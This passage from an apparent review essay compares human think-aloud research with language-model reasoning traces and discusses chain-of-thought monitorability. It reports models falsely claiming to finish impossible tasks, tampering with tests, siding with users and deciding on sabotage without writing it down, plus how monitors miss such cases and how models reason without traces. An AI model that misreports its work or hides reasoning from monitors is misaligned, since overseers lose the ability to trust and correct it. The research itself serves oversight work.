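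People's reports shifted towards whatever the instructions had suggested, and the time they took to answer shifted too. A shift in the reports alone would be a failure of veridicality, in which people did the sums as usual but misdescribed how. The shift in answer times suggests that some people really did change how they did the sums, so the researchers who asked about strategies may have created some of the strategies they found.

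### Rating your own performance

Asking people to rate themselves seems less intrusive, since they only have to pick a number. Double and Birney review two common kinds of rating. In the first, people study pairs of words and judge how likely they are to remember each pair. On average, making these judgments slightly improves memory for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", and has no effect on memory for unrelated ones. People probably make the judgment by looking at how the words are connected, which also helps them learn the pair.

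The same ratings can hurt memory when people manage their own study time. In five experiments by Mitchum and colleagues, people who rated their learning remembered fewer unrelated pairs than people who didn't, but only if the list also contained related pairs and they could decide how long to study each one. The people who gave ratings seem to have given up on the hard pairs and spent their time on the easy ones.

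In the second kind of rating, people say how confident they are in each answer. Double and Birney found that giving these ratings improved students' scores on Raven's matrices, the pattern test described earlier. Among older adults, it helped those who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't, even when their initial reasoning ability was similar. These effects cancelled out, so comparing group averages would have shown no difference.

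The word "confident" seems to cause part of the effect. The effect also appeared when people rated how confident they were that two squares had the same colour, which had nothing to do with the test. It was weaker when the researchers replaced "confident" with "likely", and it disappeared when people made irrelevant ratings that didn't use the word. Double and Birney suggest that the word reminds people of what they already believe about their abilities, which encourages some and discourages others.

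Rating their confidence can also change what people are trying to do. In one experiment, people who rated their confidence did better on a reasoning test but worse on a surprise test of the rules they had been using. They may have concentrated on getting each answer right and paid less attention to learning how the task worked. In another, rating every answer made people less accurate about how well they had done overall, which is the kind of self-knowledge researchers use the ratings to measure.

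Double and Birney ran many of these experiments themselves, with mixed results. For example, confidence ratings made no difference to how well people answered general knowledge questions. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a rating is harmless because it is short.

### Having to justify yourself to someone

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews what happens when people expect that they may have to justify their beliefs or actions to others, usually with some consequence if they do it badly. The review separates several things that occur together in daily life, including the presence of another person, being identifiable, expecting to give reasons and expecting to be evaluated. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability makes people think harder only under certain conditions.

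The effect of expecting to be judged depends heavily on whether people know the audience's views. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people wrote down their thoughts on political questions such as affirmative action. Those who expected to defend their views to a liberal expressed more liberal views, and those who expected a conservative expressed more conservative ones. Shifting toward the audience's views avoids an argument and takes little thought. People who didn't know the audience's views thought in more complex ways and considered more objections, presumably because criticism could come from either side.

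The effect also depends on when people learn that they must give reasons. In another experiment, people read the evidence from a murder trial and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this. Telling them afterward did not, because their first impressions had already shaped how they understood the rest. If people have also committed themselves to a position, they tend to spend the extra effort defending it.

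Lerner and Tetlock's third condition is whether people expect to be judged on how they decided or on how things turned out. In a business simulation by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people chose which of two products to invest in and then learned that their choice had done badly. Those who expected the experimenters to evaluate their decision process put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. People judged on process can change course and give a good reason for it, without needing their first choice to succeed as people judged on results do.

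According to the review, people think most self-critically when they learn in advance that they will have to justify their decision to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and that it has a legitimate reason to ask.

Even then, extra effort doesn't always improve judgments. When people predicted a student's grades from how many hours the student studied, irrelevant personal details made their predictions less extreme than they should have been. People who expected to justify their predictions were more prone to this mistake, probably because they tried to use everything they had been told.

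### How far this resembles scoring a trace

A model's reasoning trace is usually compared to ordinary thinking aloud. This comparison is reasonable as long as nobody scores the trace, because people who think aloud have little to gain from voicing one thought instead of another. When developers reward or penalise the contents of a trace, the closer human counterpart is accountability, where people must give reasons or expect to be judged, because the thoughts they express also have consequences.

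The comparison also shows why scoring a trace might not have the effect that developers want. Scoring seems to resemble process accountability, which often helps people, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that it could teach a model to reason more safely. But people thought most carefully when they didn't know what their audience wanted to hear, and a scoring procedure that favours the same things in every training episode works more like an audience with known views. The model doesn't have to be told those views, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If a trace can earn a good score by sounding right, there may be little pressure to improve the reasoning itself, just as the people who expected a liberal audience didn't need better arguments.

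Rewarding only the final answer, as DeepSeek mostly did in training its first reasoning model, is closer to outcome accountability, but the likeness is weaker. People judged on outcomes stick with a failing choice partly to protect their reputation, and training that reinforces correct answers can work without that motive.

Accountability affects people because they expect to be questioned, so they adjust before an interview even if it never takes place. Reinforcement learning can change a model without any such expectation. Findings about legitimacy may therefore not carry over to models, because they depend on people resenting an audience that has no right to question them.

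People can also keep their thoughts separate from what they report. Someone can privately weigh an unpopular argument and not mention it in the interview. On hard problems, a model that needs its trace as working memory is less able to do this, so pressure on what the trace contains is more likely to affect the reasoning itself. On easier problems, which the model can solve without the trace, it could learn to change the trace and leave its reasoning as it was.

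## When putting thoughts into words does harm

People recognise faces easily but struggle to describe them. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that trying to describe a face can make people worse at recognising it. They showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had half of them write down what the robber looked like while the others listed US states and their capitals. Those who described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

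Schooler and Engstler-Schooler claimed that describing something hard to put into words impairs later performance on it, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. They also found that describing colours hurt people's memory for them, while putting a spoken statement into words slightly helped. If the claim also holds for thinking aloud, it is a problem for Ericsson and Simon's theory that finding words for an image takes time but otherwise leaves the thinking unchanged.

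### The robbery video in 31 laboratories

Later studies found smaller effects, and many had too few participants to measure the effect well. In a registered replication, laboratories commit to a shared plan before they collect any data. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) describe one that used the original video. People watched it, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. Finally, they saw eight photographs, including one of the robber, and could either pick one or say he wasn't there.

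Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered the rate of correct identifications by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). No single laboratory could have distinguished an effect this small from zero.

Then one of the laboratories noticed that the tasks were in the wrong order. In the original experiment, the crossword came before the description. Before anyone had analysed the first results, the organisers decided to rerun the study in the right order. This time 22 laboratories took part, and describing the robber lowered the rate of correct identification by 16 percentage points (12 to 20). Every laboratory found an effect in the same direction.

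Moving the crossword changed two things. People now described the robber 20 minutes after seeing him, when their memory may have faded, and they went straight from the description to the line-up. Alogna and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered. An earlier meta-analysis had found less harm when a delay separated the description from the line-up, but the studies in it differed in many other ways.

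The answer matters to the police. Witnesses rarely see a line-up straight after describing a suspect, so if the harm depends on a short gap between the two, it will affect few real cases. But witnesses also rarely describe a suspect immediately after the crime, so if late descriptions cause the harm, most witnesses are at risk.

### What describing might do

One explanation is that people who describe a face then rely on their description, which is poorer than their memory of the face itself. A description like "long nose, brown hair" fits many people. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the surface*, suggest that putting a face into words makes people attend more to single features, such as the nose, and less to how the features relate to each other.

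If bad descriptions fully explained the harm, people who wrote worse descriptions should do worse at the line-up. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) points out that several studies found no such link. It also cites an experiment in which people saw two faces and described only one, yet their memory of the other was also harmed, which a bad description of the first face wouldn't explain.

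The second explanation, named in that paper's title, is that describing a face may shift people into a verbal style of processing that is wrong for recognising faces, and they may still be in it when the line-up appears. This fits the timing result, because the shift could wear off during a 20-minute crossword. But listing capitals and doing a crossword are verbal too, so the harmful style would have to be something narrower, like going through a face one feature at a time.

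A third possibility is that describing a face changes the threshold for answering without changing the memory. Suppose witnesses pick the best match only if it looks similar enough to the person they remember. Those who have just struggled to describe the robber may become more cautious and require a closer match. They will then make fewer correct identifications, but also accuse fewer innocent people.

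Both replications found some support for this. Among people who got the line-up wrong, those who had described the robber were less likely than the control group to have picked an innocent person and more likely to have said the robber wasn't there. The difference was about 12 percentage points in the first replication and 15 in the second. But damage to memory could also change the kinds of mistakes people make. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need line-ups without the robber, which these experiments didn't include.

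### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson accepted that describing faces could change performance but denied that this counted against thinking aloud. In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non-verbal experience without reactivity* (2002), he points out that the experimenters prescribed what people said, telling them to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible and to keep going for the full five minutes. Hardly anyone would do this spontaneously. In his theory, this is directed verbalization, which he already expected to change thinking.

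This is a good reply to the findings about faces, and it also covers the jam experiment, in which people had to list reasons. An experiment counts against thinking aloud only if it shows harm when people merely say what they are thinking, and Schooler had already published one that did.

### Puzzles that need an insight

In an insight problem, the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly, once the solver sees the problem differently. In one example, the solver has to explain how a dealer knows that a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." is a fake. It must be fake because nobody alive at the time could have known to count the years before Christ.

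Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) suspected in *Thoughts Beyond Words* that people solve such problems partly by searching memory in a way they can't observe or report. Talking would keep their attention on the thoughts they can report, which often mislead them.

In the first experiment, students were interrupted two minutes into each of six insight problems. One group spent the next 90 seconds writing down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the other did a crossword. Including problems solved before the interruption, the writing group solved 35.6% and the crossword group 45.8%. The crossword might have helped by giving people a break, so a second experiment added a group that worked without interruption. That group solved 51.2%, the crossword group 47.5% and the writing group 37.3%, so the break hadn't helped.

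Ericsson's objection applies here too, since the instructions asked for approaches and strategies. Writing also can't explain the whole gap, because in the first experiment the writing group was already behind before the first interruption on each problem (15.3% solved, against 21.7%), though that difference was not significant by itself. Expecting to report their strategies may already have changed how participants worked.

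Schooler and colleagues tested thinking aloud in their third and fourth experiments. They told students to say whatever crossed their minds and reminded them to talk after 15 seconds of silence. In both experiments, talkers solved fewer insight problems than silent students but about as many ordinary logic problems. In the fourth, the gap was 35 points on insight problems and less than 2 on logic problems. The logic problems were at least as hard as the insight problems, so talking wasn't simply a distraction. Talkers also took no longer on the problems they solved.

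Talkers might have stuck with a bad approach because they didn't want to admit to the experimenter that it had failed. To test this, half of the students in the fourth experiment got a hint that they might be stuck on the wrong approach and should try another. Among students who got the hint, the talkers' success rate on insight problems was still 22 percentage points lower than the silent students'. It was also 29 points lower on ordinary problems, which talking wasn't expected to affect. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people treat ordinary problems as if they needed an insight. They hadn't predicted this, and there were only about 20 students in each group and three problems of each kind.

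### More puzzles, less harm

Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg tried again in 2004 with a classic insight problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a shelf. They gave people more practice at thinking aloud and followed Ericsson and Simon's instructions more closely. They found no difference between the 34 people who thought aloud and the 18 who worked in silence.

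A single puzzle can't settle much, but the 2010 experiment mentioned earlier used 32 problems. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty gave them to 80 students, half of whom thought aloud. They had noticed that at least two of the three insight problems in the key 1993 experiments were spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. Talking might therefore have interfered with spatial thinking rather than with insight. To separate the two, they used eight problems of each kind, namely spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial ordinary and verbal ordinary.

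| Type of problem | Solved in silence | Solved aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, needs insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial, needs insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal, ordinary | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial, ordinary | 41% | 35% |

These averages leave out a few problems that almost everyone or almost nobody solved. The effect of talking differed reliably between spatial and verbal problems, but not between problems that needed insight and those that didn't. The figures for each problem show that talkers did worse on 12 of the 16 spatial problems (the paper's text gives 14) and on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones.

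The harm to performance on spatial problems was also much smaller than the 35 points in 1993. Some of it may be due to slowness, which Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for. Students had four minutes per problem, so anyone who needed longer to put shapes into words had less time to find the answer.

One of the largest drops was on a verbal puzzle. Lilies on a lake double in number every day and will cover it in 60 days. When will they cover half of it? When working silently, 70% of students gave the right answer (day 59), but only 48% did when thinking aloud. With 32 problems, though, one or two differences this large could easily arise by chance.

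### Harm on other tasks

Other experiments have found that talking hurt performance, but their results are hard to fit into one pattern. Ball and Stevens (2009), in *Evidence for a Verbally-Based Analytic Component to Insight Problem Solving*, gave 30 people sets of three words, such as "apple", "family" and "house", and asked for a word that goes with all of them ("tree"). On easy sets, people solved an average of 10.3 out of 12 in silence and 8.7 while thinking aloud. On hard sets, they solved 8.4 in silence and 10.0 while thinking aloud. The average total was 18.7 out of 24 in both conditions.

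Thinking aloud helped on the hard sets, where people get stuck and verbal overshadowing predicts that it should hurt. People also did worse on both the easy and hard sets when they had to keep repeating "1-2-3-4-5-6", which suggests that they normally solve these puzzles partly by talking to themselves. But strangely, people thinking aloud did better on the hard sets than on the easy ones. They also had to report their tactics, so they were doing more than just thinking aloud.

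Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, had 60 students interpret simple line graphs, such as one showing how maize yield depends on nitrogen and planting density. Students who studied the graphs silently and then explained them gave more correct interpretations than those who thought aloud throughout. A third group thought aloud and then explained the graphs, and a fourth thought aloud alone in the room. Neither did reliably better than the first think-aloud group, which suggests that the silent group's advantage didn't come only from having time to prepare an explanation or from working without a listener.

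Each group had only 15 students, so this result is far less conclusive than Ali and Peebles take it to be. It is still a problem for Ericsson's view, because the instructions didn't ask for reasons and there was no time limit.

### The same tasks for language models

A model can often answer with or without written reasoning, and answering without it is roughly equivalent to the silent control. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models larger versions of six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people do worse. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

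| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits an unstated grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Find the same person among five similar faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the rule | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spot a contradiction (largest set of sentences) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Compare water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
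| Choose the best of four apartments | 61% | 63% |

Written reasoning clearly hurt performance on the first three tasks. All six models tested on the face task did worse with it, five of them significantly. Most models also did worse on the grammar task, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The largest reported drop, 36 points, comes from comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview, whose reasoning Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off. Because these are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

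The vehicle task shows how this harm can arise. One feature predicted the right label for eight of the ten vehicles, while each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model got feedback after every guess and could look back at all of it. Answering directly, GPT-4o typically had all ten right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned in writing, it stayed at about eight out of ten even after 15 passes, apparently because it kept relying on the general rule. People asked to explain the labels make the same mistake. An explicit instruction to match licence plates removed the harm, so the model could reason its way to the right answers when told what to look for.

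The model's face results are less similar to the human results than they appear. A witness has to remember the robber, but the model had the original picture available while it wrote, so describing the face can't have damaged a memory of it. The description may still have led the model to rely on features that all five candidates shared.

On the other three tasks, the cause of the human difficulty may not apply to models. People forget apartment features they saw for four seconds each, but a model can reread them. Untrained people struggle with formal logic, while models were trained on a great deal of it. People do better at the cup task when they imagine the tilting, which the models probably couldn't do in either condition. These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues also had to change the tasks to suit models, and those changes may have removed the effect.

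### Reasoning in newer models

The models in that study are long out of date, and newer ones have mostly been tested on other tasks, but reasoning still lowers accuracy in some cases. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the characters in a string. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning switched on than off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on character-level tasks.

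On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where it sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

The amount of reasoning matters too, but its effect is harder to study because models write more about questions they find difficult. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions. The difficulty of the questions could explain that pattern, but limiting the reasoning reduced the problem, which is better evidence that length did some of the harm.

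*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gave models short and long versions of the same reasoning. The longer versions helped with mathematics, but padding a short version with irrelevant text did not, so the benefit came from the content of the extra words. On commonsense questions, the longer versions lowered accuracy in two of the four model families.

Reasoning rarely seems to hurt on tasks made of explicit logical steps. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with and without reasoning on the US law school admission test. In one set of 77 questions, reasoning corrected four of GPT-5's answers and six of Claude's, and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. On 1,037 further questions, it raised GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude's by 2.5. Almost all of Claude's gain came from the logical reasoning questions rather than reading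 comprehension.

Developers may sometimes want a model to lose a pattern it has learned. A model might learn social stereotypes from text much as it learns an artificial grammar from examples. If so, written reasoning might weaken both patterns. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this idea. Reasoning reduced bias in some cases, but the experiments also showed important limits to the parallel with grammar learning.

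## How much of a model's reasoning appears in its trace

A monitor that reads a trace sees only what the model wrote, not the reasoning that happens inside the network between one token and the next. The model's architecture limits how much reasoning can happen without being written down.

### Why long chains of steps need writing

A transformer passes information only upwards through its layers while it produces a token, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take before it writes something. Suppose a model with 60 layers has to scramble a number 200 times by a fixed recipe, where each round needs the result of the one before and there is no shortcut. If a round takes at least one layer, the model can't get past round 60 without writing.

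Writing filler words first would let the model work on more things at once, but it wouldn't allow a longer chain of steps. Although the model can use its internal results from earlier tokens, each layer can still use only what lower layers produced.

Writing down an intermediate result helps because the model reads it back in at the first layer and can use all 60 layers again. Notes after rounds 50, 100 and 150 would be enough to finish the task. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working on a hard maths problem.

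Korbak and colleagues combine this need for working memory with a second claim, that people can by default understand what a model writes, and call the pair the "externalized reasoning property". The architecture guarantees only the need for working memory. People can understand the text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do, but a model could in principle use words with private meanings.

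Even when both halves hold, the trace may leave out some of the reasoning that matters. A model that sabotages a program might have to write out a long analysis of the code, which looks like ordinary work, but deciding to sabotage the program could take so few steps that the model never needs to write them down.

### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its trace. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning (necessity), or it may be able to but tend to write it out anyway (propensity).

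A trace gives stronger assurance when a model has to write out its reasoning to do a task (necessity) than when it only tends to (propensity). If a cyberattack takes more planning than a model can do without writing, a readable trace with no such planning is good evidence that the model isn't carrying out the attack. With propensity, a trace that describes cheating is still good evidence of cheating, but a trace that doesn't mention cheating is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the model could have cheated without writing about it.

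OpenAI's tests include an example of this weakness. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the OpenAI post described earlier, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because tools failed or information was missing, then checked whether the models lied about having finished. Some of the lies left no sign in the trace, probably because claiming to have done a job takes no planning. In the paper's other tests of misbehaviour, the only misses the researchers could find seemed to come from wrong labels in the test data.

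A model may also fail to mention cheating because its reasoning does not classify the action as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about actions it counted as cheating. Models that acknowledged the actions often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A monitor that looks for signs of guilt would miss such cases.

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Developers can check by having the model attempt the task without a trace. If it fails, it probably needs the trace, but a later model may not.

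### Scoring what a monitor catches

To compare models, researchers need a score for monitorability. Simple accuracy won't do. If a model misbehaves in 5 runs out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues instead use a score called g-mean squared:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other runs that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and doesn't flag 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run, or none, scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

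Unlike F1, a common alternative, G-mean squared doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, which matters when a new model behaves better than an old one. For a monitor that is right on 99% of both kinds of run, F1 is 0.99 if half the runs involve misbehaviour and about 0.66 if only one in 100 does. G-mean squared is 0.98 in both cases. But it treats missed misbehaviour and false alarms as equally bad, and Guan and colleagues say that catching misbehaviour matters more when safety is at stake.

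To calculate the score, researchers must know what the model actually did. They can sometimes infer this from the outcome. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have tampered with something.

A correct answer sometimes shows which method the model used. In one physics problem, a muon (a short-lived particle) travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second, and the model has to find its speed. Dividing distance by time gives a speed faster than light. A model that gets the right answer, about 86% of the speed of light, has almost certainly used relativity, so the monitor should find relativity in the trace. Guan and colleagues count only true positives here, because a model that answers incorrectly may still have used relativity and made an arithmetic mistake.

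### Planting an influence

It is harder to tell whether something swayed a model's answer. Guan and colleagues test for this by running the model with and without a planted influence, such as a note saying that a professor chose option D.

In one example, a question has four options and a note points to D. Without the note, the model guesses and picks D 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the note 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The note decided 80 of every 85 D answers, but researchers who see only the answers can be sure only that it caused the 60-point increase.

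A monitor therefore gets full marks for true positives if it flags at least 60 of the 85. If it flags 51, it gets 51/60, or 0.85. Guan and colleagues multiply this by an average of two true negative rates, one for runs without the note and one for runs where the model saw the note but didn't pick D:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}_{\text{adjusted}} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{with}} \times \text{TNR}_{\text{without}}}$$

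If both true negative rates are 0.9, the score is 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77. The rule is lenient because a monitor could miss 20 of the 80 answers determined by the note and still receive full credit for true positives.

In both conditions, the researchers told the monitor that the model had seen the note, so the only difference was what the model produced. They also wrote examples in which the model mentions the note without being swayed by it. The monitor rarely flagged these, which suggests that it did more than look for a mention.

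Some of the planted influences are more natural than a professor's note. In one test, the model reads a personal story and judges whether its author was in the wrong. The influence is that the story's author is the user rather than somebody else. OpenAI found very low monitorability on this group of tests, which look for a tendency to side with the user. Siding with the user takes no extra steps, so low monitorability is expected when a monitor can rely only on propensity.

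### Predicting the next answer

Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is a stricter standard than monitorability, and Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring mostly doesn't require it. For example, a trace might misdescribe how a model solved a problem but still reveal that the model plans to tamper with the tests. A faithful trace can also be useless for monitoring if it is in a language the monitor can't read.

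Nobody can observe a model's computation in full, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the trace may have contributed little to it.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use a different test, based on prediction. One model decides, for example, whether a patient is likely to have diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees that patient's details and the first model's answer. It then predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient, perhaps one with a higher genetic risk. It makes the prediction once without the first model's trace and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain compares the predictor's accuracy *a* in the two cases:

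$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with trace}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10/0.30, so the trace removes a third of the predictor's errors.

Three small open models scored between 29.8% and 38.4% before any further training. They couldn't have reached 100%, because they didn't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right only 60% of the time. This inconsistency limited the possible gain to between 64% and 73%.

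When the details of the second patient led the model to change its answer, reading the trace made the predictor 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate, even though these are the cases where traces would have been most useful. The overall gain therefore came from cases in which the model's answer stayed the same.

A low score can also reflect erratic answers more than a bad trace. One of the three models, Olmo3-7B, based its diabetes answers almost entirely on blood glucose and named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After it was trained to reason within a set number of tokens, it still stressed glucose in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The gain on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

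A silent control can show whether writing changed the reasoning, but simulatability gain and the planted-influence test cannot. In the planted-influence test, the model writes a trace with or without the planted influence. The test measures veridicality, as Maier's swinging-rope experiment did. Measuring simulatability gain changes only what the predictor reads. A model could score high on both and still have reasoned differently than it would have without writing. Switching the trace off is closer to a silent control, but on hard tasks it also removes the model's working memory.

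### What models can now do without a trace

Models have recently become much better at working without a reasoning trace. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

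A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long Astra took. Astra's figure could be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

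Another estimate, based on a wider range of tasks, was similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long humans take on tasks that Astra gets right half the time without a trace. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

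Astra made especially clear gains on tasks that require sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. According to the working-memory argument, a model should need its trace for these tasks. The argument still holds for long enough chains, but Astra can do more before it has to write.

### The decline in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its traces are less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI calling the change "a substantial decrease".

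OpenAI also found that Astra misbehaved less often than Sol. That alone would not lower the true positive rate, which counts only the runs in which a model misbehaved. But better training could change the kind of misbehaviour that remains. If it removed mostly the elaborate kind, which a model plans in its trace, and left the kind that takes no planning, monitors would catch a smaller share of what was left, even if Astra wrote as openly as Sol about any particular act.

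OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only moderately reassuring, because Astra's results without a trace show that it can leave much more of its reasoning unwritten than earlier models could.

Other models share Astra's problem. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but still considers the traces legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

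### How traces become less informative when nobody scores them

Traces can become less informative even if a developer doesn't score them, because a more capable model needs to write less. Similarly, people have less to say aloud about a skill they have practised.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI trace part of the change to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity:

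$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the OpenAI study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace.

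One likely reason some of a model's reasoning is missing from its trace is that human writing leaves out steps. A text may give 24 × 36 = 864 without showing the working. To predict "864", a model has to do the multiplication internally or recall the answer. Training that rewards better predictions therefore also rewards doing more computation between one token and the next.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and ability without a trace are strongly correlated. A correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction itself, since newer models differ from older ones in other ways too. But lower perplexity is a main goal of pretraining, so developers can hardly avoid the effect by leaving traces alone.

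A model's architecture can increase how much it reasons without a trace. A "looped" transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example looped three times, its limit would rise from 60 rounds to 180. The OpenAI study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace. Media reports said that Astra uses a looped design, though Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Redwood Research (2026) warns that such designs could rapidly make traces much harder to monitor, as could agents that send each other internal states instead of text.

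Limits on length are another possible cause. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested ThinkPrune, a training method that cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens and rewards only a correct answer. Nobody grades the reasoning, but a model that writes too much is cut off before it answers, so training favours shorter traces. This could remove passages a monitor needs, but ThinkPrune shortened one model's traces by 42% without lowering its simulatability gain.

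Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that faithfulness usually fell across all the methods they tried for shortening traces, mainly because answers became less consistent. Monitorability was mostly preserved, except under very heavy compression. A model may need only one sentence to admit that a user's opinion swayed its answer, and that fits easily into a short trace.

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to do reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models with a roughly hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal levels of ability. In general, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly.

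A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept higher running costs and slightly weaker performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax in practice is uncertain.

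## What models do when they know they are watched

A model that usually writes informative reasoning traces might write different ones after reading that a monitor will check them. This could happen without further training, because only the model's input changes.

Researchers call a model test-aware, or evaluation-aware, if it treats a situation as a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) uses the term for what a model's output suggests, without claiming that models are aware as people are. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls a model evaluation-invariant to the extent that it behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test.

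A test and a monitor also give a model different reasons to change its behavior. If nothing in a test is real, complying with a harmful request does no harm, which could make a model more willing to comply. A monitor suggests that somebody cares what the model does and may step in.

### Where the information comes from

A prompt may state that the model is in a test or that a monitor reads its trace. Details of the task can also reveal that it is a test. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as a pair asking for a social media post against vaccines. One request named a forum with a plausible web address, and the other named a forum whose address contained the word "mock". The prompt never explained that such addresses are fake, so that information had to come from the model's training data.

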